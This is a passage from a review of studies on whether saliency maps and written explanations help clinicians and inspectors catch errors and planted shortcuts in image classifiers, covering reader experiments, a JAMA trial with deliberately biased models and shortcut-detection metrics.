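| Wollek and colleagues: prediction | 70.2% | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| Wollek and colleagues: prediction and map | 71.3% | 81.9% | 57.6% |
| Rainey and colleagues: X-ray alone | 52.2% | 49.2% | 62.3% |
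| Rainey and colleagues: heatmap | 52.8% | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| Rainey and colleagues: heatmap and diagnosis | 60.6% | 62.6% | 57.5% |

When readers have seen the AI's prediction on a yes-or-no question, answering correctly when the AI is wrong means overruling it. In those cases, the last two columns are the follow rate and the overrule rate.

The radiographers' overall accuracy stayed about the same after they saw the heatmap and rose after they saw the diagnosis. After the heatmap, students' accuracy fell from 49.9% to 45.6%, while qualified radiographers' accuracy stayed at about 57%. The only statistically significant change after the heatmap was on examinations that showed an abnormality, where accuracy averaged over the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6%. It then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Most of the fall came from the students, whose accuracy on these examinations went from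 63.3% to 50.7%.

The order of events may explain this. A participant who sees a heatmap without a diagnosis has to guess what the colours mean. A student who suspects a fracture where the heatmap is blank may conclude that the AI found none. The diagnosis alone may not fully explain the recovery, because the last answer concerned the whole examination, and by then the participant had seen every view of the limb.

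When the AI was wrong, readers' accuracy fell after they saw the heatmap and fell slightly further after they saw the diagnosis. The published figures weight each examination equally. Weighting each answer equally instead gives an accuracy of roughly 58% before the heatmap, 55% after it and 57% after the diagnosis, so only the drop after the heatmap appears under both weightings.

Unaided, the radiographers were correct more often on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%), so the people and the network struggled with different images. A tool that told people when to trust the AI could have helped them a lot. Instead, participants ended up agreeing with the AI more often both when it was right (from 49.2% to 62.6%) and when it was wrong (from 37.7% to 42.5%).

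Still, this is weak evidence about clinical work. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone and 3% a diagnostic display, and their starting accuracy was close to chance. Neither study had a group that looked twice without a map, so an effect of the second look could hide an effect of the map or be mistaken for one.

### Good explanations of wrong predictions

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by showing different X-rays under each condition. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with the suggestion and a Grad-CAM map, 20 with the suggestion and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time. Participants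 rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". They believed that each set of 20 suggestions came from a different AI, but one network made them all.

Averaged over all the X-rays, readers' performance did not differ significantly between conditions. Kayser and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues of AI tools for finding lung nodules, in which location maps did not improve performance either.

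Kayser and colleagues also considered how clinically correct each explanation was, which three experienced radiologists had rated from 1 to 7. This is different from whether the prediction was correct, because a map can mark a real abnormality when the diagnosis is wrong, or healthy lung when the diagnosis is right. The team split the ratings at the median and named the four combinations of correct or incorrect prediction and high- or low-rated explanation.

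| Name | Prediction | Explanation | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Rated high | The AI suggests pneumonia, and most participants agree. |
| Confusing | Right | Rated low | The AI suggests aspiration (food or fluid in the airways). Participants do worse than with no explanation. |
| Misleading | Wrong | Rated high | The AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the explanation leads participants to agree. |
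| Revealing | Wrong | Rated low | The AI suggests a collapsed part of the lung. The poor explanation helps participants see the mistake. |

Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points in the confusing and misleading cases, compared with no explanation. They should help in the convincing and revealing cases. The team reports that accuracy there was 6.3 points higher with maps and text together than with no explanation, and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone, so maps alone must have raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

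This suggests that participants treated the map as evidence about the diagnosis, giving the AI more credit when the coloured area contained something abnormal and less when it didn't. That is reasonable, but how much it helps depends on how often the quality of the map matches the correctness of the prediction. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong suggestions generally came with much less correct explanations. However, they picked the 80 X-rays from a pool of 160, partly to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so the lack of an overall benefit applies to that selection. The average effect might be better in a random sample of the network's output, where the helpful combinations might be more common, and could be worse with a different network whose false alarms came with more plausible maps.

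### Rejecting a correct prediction because of its map

In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists each judged ultrasound images from 300 patients, first on their own and then, more than two weeks later, with an AI's help. The AI provided a probability of cancer, up to three suggested risk grades and a heatmap. It was right on 78% of the patients. With its help, the radiologists found 74.0% of the cancers, up from 67.9%, and recognised benign lesions about as often as before.

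One of these patients had a malignant lesion, and the AI classified it correctly. All eight radiologists had initially called it benign. Seven thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their benign diagnosis.

In another patient, the AI wrongly predicted cancer. Six of the eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region. Six kept their correct diagnosis of benign, and the other two changed to malignant.

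Both times, the radiologists looked at the supposed evidence, found it irrelevant and went with their own judgement, which is what many people hope a heatmap will enable experts to do. Whether this helped the patient depended on whether the prediction was right, which they could not determine from the heatmap.

Radiologists also sometimes disagreed with the AI when they found its heatmap relevant. In one case, the AI called a malignant lesion benign and all eight radiologists found the heatmap relevant, but six still diagnosed cancer. In another, the AI correctly called a lesion benign and all eight again found the heatmap relevant, but five kept their mistaken diagnosis of cancer.

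These examples don't show how common each pattern is, because Zhong and colleagues chose them. The radiologists also estimated how much of the lesion each heatmap covered, and they changed the risk grade mainly when it covered at least half. The team sees this as a possible safeguard against inappropriate reliance, but it would also keep radiologists from following some good advice.

The link between heatmap and decision is uncertain in this study. According to the main text, radiologists changed their diagnoses only when they considered the heatmap relevant. But the supplement describes four more patients for whom several radiologists switched to the AI's correct diagnosis even though everyone thought the heatmap was misplaced. One of these accounts must be wrong. Nobody saw the AI's probability without a heatmap, so the seven radiologists might have rejected the correct prediction even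 without one.

### Adding words to the map

Written explanations made overreliance worse in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. The network had learned from real radiology reports to write a sentence or two about each suggestion, so the text described the location, size and severity of a finding much as a colleague might. When a suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were right 6.2 percentage points less often than participants who saw only maps. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a highly rated text than when it came with no explanation.

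Text did better than maps in one case, which points to the same cause. When the AI's suggestion was correct but its explanation was poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text. They were less likely to reject a suggestion because of a poor text than because of a poor map. Overall, they agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the AI in general, without making them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

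Kayser and colleagues suggest that text led doctors to accept the most errors because it sounds assertive and human. The doctors' opinions fit that suggestion. On average, they judged the AI with maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. About 78% ranked text first or second among the four conditions, and about 77% ranked maps third or last. A hospital that chose explanations by doctors' preferences would therefore have picked text, despite the errors it led them to accept.

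Adding a map to the text removed much of the problem. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw both were right 7.3 percentage points more often than those who saw text alone. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion (good explanations for correct suggestions, poor ones for wrong suggestions), the combination had the highest accuracy of the four conditions, 7.1 percentage points above text alone.

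This is probably because readers can check the text and the map against each other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the top of the right one, the reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing the diagnosis. The experiment did not test this explanation, but its timings count against a simpler one, that people with more to read took longer and thought harder. Participants spent almost as long per X-ray with text alone (42.8 seconds) as with both (43.1 seconds), but did worse. They spent 39.6 seconds with maps alone and 36.0 seconds with only the AI's suggestion.

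These differences are modest, and several barely reach statistical significance in an analysis with many comparisons. Still, the team preregistered the experiment, and it is one of the few that vary the form of the explanation while keeping the AI the same.

Large language models now make it easy to add text to any map. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to explain seven kinds of AI visualisation, including an anomaly heatmap of a circuit board from the study by Senoner and colleagues. The text for the heatmap explained how to interpret the colours, pointed out a bright area near a connector and advised an inspector to look there for a missing or faulty part. Each of the 128 people recruited online saw the visualisations both with and without the text.

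After each one, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. For the circuit board, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.53 points, the largest gain among the seven visualisations. Across all seven, perceived trust rose by 0.26 points. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar to those of the full group.

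This study measured perceived understanding and trust, but participants didn't have to decide whether the board was defective or whether the AI had made a mistake. The ratings therefore don't show whether greater trust was an improvement or a danger, which depends on whether the prediction was right. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and recommend testing error detection for high-stakes uses.

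Another reason for caution is that the text about the circuit board included the gain in balanced accuracy that Senoner and colleagues had found among factory workers. The text therefore recommended the heatmap as well as explaining it, which could increase people's trust even if they understood the heatmap no better than before.

The good result for maps with text in the X-ray experiment may not carry over either. In that experiment, the network wrote its text from the X-ray and its own prediction, so the text and the map could disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its text from the finished heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the wrong component, the text will probably direct the inspector to the same component without adding independent evidence.

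### Boxes, speed and simulated advice

A mark on the image can also make people decide faster. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) describes an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, published in the society's journal *Radiology*. They gave eight chest X-rays each to 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians looked at each X-ray without help, saw an AI's advice, then settled on a diagnosis. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or similar images from earlier patients, and it was wrong in a quarter of cases.

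| Correct diagnoses | Box around the area | Similar earlier images |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, there was no evidence of a difference between the two explanations, and about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either one. (The physicians would no doubt have made some of these errors by themselves. And since a physician can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, the overrule rate may have been higher than the accuracy.)

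Even if the small difference on wrong advice is real, physicians would be more accurate overall with boxes than with similar images unless the AI were wrong in more than 75% of cases. With advice that is right three-quarters of the time, they would reach the correct diagnosis in about 75.5% of cases with boxes and about 70.5% with similar images.

Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with a box. The team combined speed and agreement in a measure it called simple trust, roughly "reliance without verification", based on how quickly a physician followed the advice or departed from it. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong.

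Paul Yi, one of the senior authors, warns against relying too much on the computer. The results support a narrower concern, that physicians shown boxes checked less before deciding, although they did not make significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Checking less made little difference in this experiment, since the physicians who spent longer on the similar images caught hardly any more errors. It could do more harm where a careful look would reveal the mistake, as it often does on a circuit board.

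The team simulated the AI's advice, confidence and boxes in this experiment, and made the boxes less precise when the stated confidence was low. The results therefore concern how a mark affects a physician, not how well any method computes one. The same applies to a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, whose marks did not come from a working network either. Kayser and colleagues summarise its result as better diagnosis by physicians who were not experts in the task. However, all the advice in that study was correct, so it shows that good marks can help non-specialists but doesn't test the effect of bad ones.

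The experiment by Prinster and colleagues also had no group that received the advice alone, so we can't tell whether boxes raised accuracy when the advice was correct or similar images lowered it. A physician who sees several earlier patients with pneumonia may well become less certain about the present one.

### What the designs can and cannot separate

To measure what a map adds, an experiment needs a condition in which people see the same prediction without it. Wollek and colleagues always showed the prediction without the map first, so the radiologists had already given an answer when they saw the map. People may be reluctant to change their answers, so this order could understate how much a map affects someone who sees it from the start. Kayser and colleagues handled this better by randomizing the order, as did Senoner and colleagues by randomly assigning each worker or radiologist to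 a single condition.

Experiments need frequent AI errors to estimate the overrule rate precisely, but those errors also change how people treat the AI. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 5. After only three examinations, from a set on which the AI was wrong nearly half the time, trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. People have much less reason to study an AI's map after seeing it succeed a hundred times in a row than just after seeing it fail, so overrule rates from these experiments are probably higher than a hospital should expect from a more accurate AI. Comparisons between two kinds of explanation under the same conditions are safer, though their results could also change if people stopped looking at the maps.

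With simulated advice, a team can combine any mark with any diagnosis and measure how people respond to each combination. How often each combination occurs in practice depends on the network, so measuring that requires real maps and a fair sample of the images the network will be used on. Kayser and colleagues used real maps but selected the images, so their results are most informative about what happens within each of the four combinations.

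None of these experiments can show whether readers recognise that a model is right for the right reasons, because the teams knew which predictions were correct but not what evidence the network had used for any particular image. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, radiologists judged whether the content of the explanations was clinically correct. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, they judged how much of the lesion the colour covered. Both judgements are about the map and the patient, so they apply to the model only if the map faithfully shows the evidence the model used.

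Scoring only the diagnosis can also penalize readers who understand the model. If a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because a faithful map highlights a text marker, the experiment records a mistake, even though the doctor has understood what the model relied on. The seven radiologists who rejected the correct cancer prediction may have been right about the AI in this way, although they were wrong about the patient. To give such readers credit, an experimenter would have to know what the model relied on, for instance by building a model with a known shortcut, and then ask people about the model as well as the patient.

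## Experiments with models known to use the wrong evidence

Several teams have built classifiers that rely on a known shortcut and then tested whether saliency maps reveal it. Some maps marked the shortcut clearly, but people who looked at them often failed to tell these classifiers from sound ones, partly because maps of sound classifiers can mark the same feature.

### From a planted tag to a verdict

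In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays from the CheXpert collection. In one version of the experiment, they added a hospital tag to the lower left corner of every training image that showed an enlarged heart, and to no others. Because the tag separated the two labels perfectly and the heart's appearance does not, the tag was the easiest thing for the network to learn.

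An ordinary accuracy test can't show that this network relies on the tags, because the test images have tags in the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues paired an X-ray that showed an enlarged heart with one that didn't, the network gave the first the higher score almost every time. It did better than a network trained without tags, so a hospital that compared the two on test results alone would choose the one that relies on them.

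Researchers must then confirm that the model relies on the tag, since it might have learned mostly about hearts anyway. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests this by adding the tag to images that the model doesn't assign to the tagged class and measuring the share that then move to that class. The paper treats the model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% move. It accepts a model as sound only if fewer than 10% move for every class and every planted shortcut.

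Suppose a radiologist sees an X-ray with a tag in the image, the label "enlarged heart" and a map with a bright patch on the tag. The heart really is enlarged, so a correct diagnosis wouldn't show whether the radiologist noticed the patch. The experimenter has to ask about the model, for instance whether the radiologist would recommend it to a hospital. Some participants must also see maps from a sound model, because a person who distrusts all AI would reject the model that relies on the tag without having noticed anything wrong. The main result is the difference between the ratings of the two models.

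None of the teams below took radiologists through all of these steps. Some asked clinicians for diagnoses, some asked other people about the model, and some scored the maps by computer.

### Clinicians advised by a biased model

The largest experiment is the *JAMA* trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which Senoner and colleagues contrast with their own results. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the team randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see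 the predictions alone.

*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that each clinician first judged two patients without AI, as a baseline, and then six with it. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and others from models the team had deliberately biased, such as one that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The article counts 572 participants, but the two randomised groups add up to 457.

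| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction alone | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points (calculated from unrounded results), which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. With the standard model, they added 1.5 points. If heatmaps had worked as a warning, they should have helped far more with the biased models than with the standard one.

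The heatmaps did give clinicians a sign that the biased pneumonia model was using the wrong evidence. The team had made this model by training a network to predict age and presenting its output as a likelihood of pneumonia. In an example from the University of Michigan, the heatmap marked the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density indicates age, and left the lungs largely unmarked. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

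A clinician who noticed the problem and ignored the prediction would presumably do about as well as without AI. If everyone with a heatmap had done that, the heatmaps would have recovered all 11.3 points lost. They recovered 2.3, about what we would expect if one clinician in five had noticed, but the difference may be due to chance, so the true share could be zero. This estimate is rough because the trial scored diagnoses, not clinicians' opinions of the model, and some clinicians may have found the map strange but still let the prediction sway them.

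Jabbour suggests that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. That was difficult here because bones appear on every chest X-ray. Nothing on the map looked out of place the way a bright text marker would, and clinicians had to work out that a model marking bones was estimating age. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so most had no reason to look for this bias.

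The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. That review does not protect against a model that uses the wrong evidence if the clinician sees a map like this one and accepts the diagnosis.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues examine why maps seem to reveal shortcuts in published demonstrations but not in practice. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. Researchers who publish a map that highlights such a tag usually planted it or already suspected that the model used it, so they know which images to open and where to look.

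The team trained models on hand X-rays (to place a child in one of five stages of bone development), on knee X-rays and on photographs of ten dog breeds. It added one of three shortcuts to the images of a single class: a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background. The team then computed maps for each model with four methods that colour individual pixels: gradient maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

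The team compared maps using the structural similarity index, the same measure used to score the circuit boards at Siemens. As a rule of thumb, the team treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as strong. The ranges below cover the four methods on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Maps it compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The shortcut model's map of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal map that marks only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
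| Cause for concern | The shortcut model's and the sound model's maps of an image without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The shortcut model's and the sound model's maps of an image with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high value is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The first row describes someone who already suspects the shortcut and opens an image that contains it. For the tag, that person sees a map quite close to the ideal one. For the blur, the map hardly resembles the ideal one at all. (An appendix table with a different label gives the blur values between 0.49 and 0.92, and if it measures the same thing, the result for the blur is much less secure. Adebayo and colleagues do cite a separate assessment by Zhou and colleagues in 2021 that also found such maps ineffective for shortcuts people can't see.)

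The second row describes the engineer, who doesn't know about the tag and happens to open images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer, as would be the case if the shortcut model's maps looked like a sound model's. Their numbers support this less directly than the paper suggests, since three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which by their own rule means the maps look rather different. But the engineer has only one model and can't compare it with a sound counterpart. Even if the engineer had both, a difference between the maps wouldn't show which model had the shortcut, and two sound models might differ just as much.

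For a map to reveal a tag, someone has to open an image that carries the tag, compute the map for the class the tag goes with, and recognise the bright patch as a problem. The first step can fail by chance. If a marker appears on 2% of a hospital's X-rays, a person who looks at 30 randomly chosen maps has only a 45% chance of seeing at least one with the marker.

Software could in principle list the kinds of wrong evidence a model might be using. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts for testing. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

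### False alarms on sound models

An engineer who suspects the tag may make the opposite mistake and conclude from a saliency map that a model relies on the tag when it doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues also gave tagged images to sound models, which ignore the tag when choosing a label, and measured how closely the resulting maps resembled the ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows these values alongside those for models that do rely on the tag.

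| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, sound model | Knees, shortcut model | Knees, sound model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

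On the hand X-rays, the two models' maps differ enough that a careful viewer might learn to tell them apart, at least when comparing them side by side. On the dog photographs, the difference nearly disappears, and plain gradient maps make the sound model look slightly more dependent on the tag than the model that uses it. A viewer who took a bright tag on the map as proof of a shortcut would reject good models.

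A sound model might respond slightly to the tag without ever changing its label because of it. The map would then be accurate but easy to misread. Or the method may tend to mark sharp edges, such as those of printed letters, whatever the model does. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on finding shortcuts by editing X-rays, mentions studies in which maps barely changed after the network's weights were scrambled, which fits the second explanation.

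### What people concluded about the model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The team warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores.

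TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) requires someone to name a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collect images that show it. The method finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these images from random ones. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for that class.

| Median recommendation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, sound model | Warned, shortcut model |
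|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who received both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Participants who received the warning but no explanation rated the shortcut model above the sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues count the SmoothGrad maps as a failure because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. That is fair if the question is whether maps would keep a bad model out of use. But people who saw maps rated the shortcut model a point below the sound one, whether or not they were warned, while unwarned people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. Among unwarned participants, the team reports a statistically significant difference between seeing maps and seeing predictions alone. So the maps seem to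 have made people hesitate. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and few of these participants would have had the training to judge an X-ray.

An earlier experiment made the task easier by telling people which two things to compare, the picture and its caption. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was often or always wrong. To find out whether a network used the picture or the caption, the team tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had used the picture.

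Fifty lay people from Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at saliency maps from one of two networks. One network was trained with captions that were always right, and the other with captions that gave no information about the object. In each of six tasks, participants saw four images with their maps and rated, from 1 to 10, how important the picture and the caption each were to the model.

Participants identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty people did six tasks each, and if their 300 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 58%. Participants were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right, so a manager couldn't have used their confidence to tell good verdicts from bad ones.

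The mistakes on the cab pictures resemble the false alarms above. Both networks relied mainly on the picture of the cab. Participants thought the caption mattered more than the picture when the training captions had always been right, but saw no clear difference between the two when the captions had been uninformative. The maps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

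The participants were lay people who saw four images per task, and Kim and colleagues had some interest in saliency maps doing badly because they were presenting a rival method. Still, the participants didn't need medical knowledge to see whether a map marked a cab or the word "cab", and they even knew which shortcut to consider.

### Whether the method or the viewer is at fault

The choice of saliency method is part of the problem. Sun and colleagues compared six saliency methods on their X-rays, with the shortcut in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The shortcuts they tested were the tag, vertical bright lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, and a slanted patch that hid the lower part of the image.

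Their first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the shortcut's pixels that fall within the most strongly marked tenth of the map. On a 320 by 320 image, that tenth is 10,240 pixels. If a tag covers 800 pixels and 600 of them fall in that tenth, the map scores 0.75, while a map of random noise would score about 0.1. Scores for shortcuts of different sizes aren't comparable, because a shortcut that covers a fifth of the image can't score more than 0.5 even on a perfect map. The second measure is the correlation between an image's maps with and without the shortcut. The team used only images whose label changed when the shortcut was added or removed, so a good map should change too.

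Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the two gradient-based methods, did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the shortcut. SHAP divides the image into blocks and estimates how much each contributes to the score. It did extremely well on the tag, which fits inside a block, but struggled with the bright lines. Attri-Net did best overall. It is a network that first draws a map for each disease and then predicts from the maps alone, so the maps are part of the calculation and not an estimate made afterwards. On the difficult example with bright lines, only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could interpret.

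Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding shortcuts. Their results support this for a visible shortcut whose position the tester knows. The computer that scored the maps had the exact outline of each shortcut, which is much more help than a warning. There were no results for some models trained with the shortcut in every positive image, because no test image changed its label. This is odd because those models should depend on the shortcut the most. The team says experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

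Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, looked for information in the maps that people overlook by replacing the human viewer with another classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on images of simple drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart using heatmaps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on heatmaps from the other 60.

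It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise over the whole image. It was right 84% to 90% of the time on images that belonged to the class linked to the shortcut but didn't contain the shortcut. This counts against the conclusion that such maps contain no sign of an unknown shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see the signs.

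They also criticise Adebayo and colleagues' measures. In a test with made-up heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.97 on known-shortcut detection, nearly as high as the 1.00 of a perfect map. This may be specific to the simple test images, because Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity of almost zero between two of their own random images. Still, it is a good reason to trust the above comparisons between models more than any single value.

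The classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it later had to detect. No hospital has such a set of models, and a team that could supply one would already know about the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that the information needed to detect the shortcut exists, but not how anyone would use it to check a single model with an unknown fault.

### Newer planted-shortcut tests

Recent work has moved from asking a person to look at one map at a time to examining many maps together. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most analyses of this kind go image by image and assume that a person could see the shortcut. A network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray although people see no clear sign of it, and a map that marks the relevant pixels would mean little to them.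 Achara and colleagues propose an automatic, quantitative audit across many maps instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a 2019 method that clusters the maps of many images, so that a group with marks in one corner could stand out even if nobody had thought to check that corner.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) repeats the planted-tag design with finer steps. It adds a coloured square to the corner of some of the dog pictures in a training set, varying the share from 0 to 100% over 17 levels, and trains the same small network at each level. Its maps show which parts of an influential training image affected a prediction, and they are scored by how much of their strongest marking falls inside the square.

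*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a shortcut much closer to hospital practice. In its training data, every patient with a pneumothorax also has a chest drain, so a classifier can detect the treatment instead of the disease. An AI judge sees rows of X-rays, marked with the patches where one internal feature of the model responds most, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely that feature is to be a shortcut. Its instructions list things to suspect, including drains, wires, pacemakers, image borders and printed text. An AI judge can look at far more maps than a radiologist, but with such a list it still mostly searches for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

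None of these experiments used images of manufactured parts. A factory version would be simple to build. Researchers could, for example, put the same sticker on every defective board in the training set and ask inspectors to approve or reject the model. The model would have to be a classifier trained on labelled defects, unlike the AI at Siemens, which could only have flagged the sticker as an anomaly.

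### When a map can expose a shortcut

In these experiments, a map arguably helps only if the shortcut is visible, lies apart from the disease, and is something the viewer already suspects. There is good evidence that visibility matters. Maps marked the tag far better than they marked the blur, and in the *JAMA* trial, clinicians who saw the bones marked didn't think of age.

The argument that separation from the disease makes a shortcut easier to spot rests more on reasoning than on experiment, because none of the teams compared a shortcut overlapping the disease with the same shortcut elsewhere in the image. A chest drain often runs close to the trapped air it is meant to remove. A Grad-CAM patch 32 pixels wide can cover both, so a radiologist would see a mark in the right place and have no reason to object. But separation is not enough, since the bones lay outside the lungs and clinicians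 still followed the model.

Suspicion is the most doubtful of the three. Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model the same rating with and without a warning. Even when Kim and colleagues named the caption in the question, people did no better than guessing. The radiologists who worked with Wollek and colleagues did notice that the model focused on chest tubes, but they may well have known that such tubes are a common shortcut. Knowing what to look for probably helps a viewer choose the right images, but it isn't enough to determine whether a bright tag is a false alarm.

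Defenders of maps can reply that a safeguard needn't catch everything to be worth having. The *JAMA* figures give this some support, since accuracy was higher with heatmaps for both kinds of model. Suppose that a share $b$ of cases comes with predictions from a biased model and the rest with predictions from the standard one. With heatmaps, clinicians do better than they would without AI as long as

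$$4.4(1-b)-9.1b>0,$$

that is, as long as $b$ is below about 33%. Without heatmaps, the same calculation with 2.9 and 11.3 gives about 20%. So heatmaps may let clinicians tolerate more bias before the AI does harm, although the estimate depends partly on the 2.3 points that could be due to chance. And where every prediction comes from the biased model, clinicians with heatmaps still do nine points worse than clinicians with no AI at all.

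The reply is stronger for the people who test a model before a hospital buys it. If ten reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a shortcut, the chance that at least one notices it is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers who look at the same maps will tend to miss the same things. Adding reviewers also makes a false alarm more likely. If each has an independent 10% chance of suspecting a sound model, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 65%.

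A weak suspicion is therefore useful only if someone can check it by other means. A tag is easy to test by covering it or pasting it onto other X-rays and seeing whether the model's labels change. To test for reliance on a patient's age, which can't be covered, a hospital can compare the model's false alarms for pneumonia in patients over and under 80, without using saliency maps.

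## Computer tests of whether the maps mark the right place

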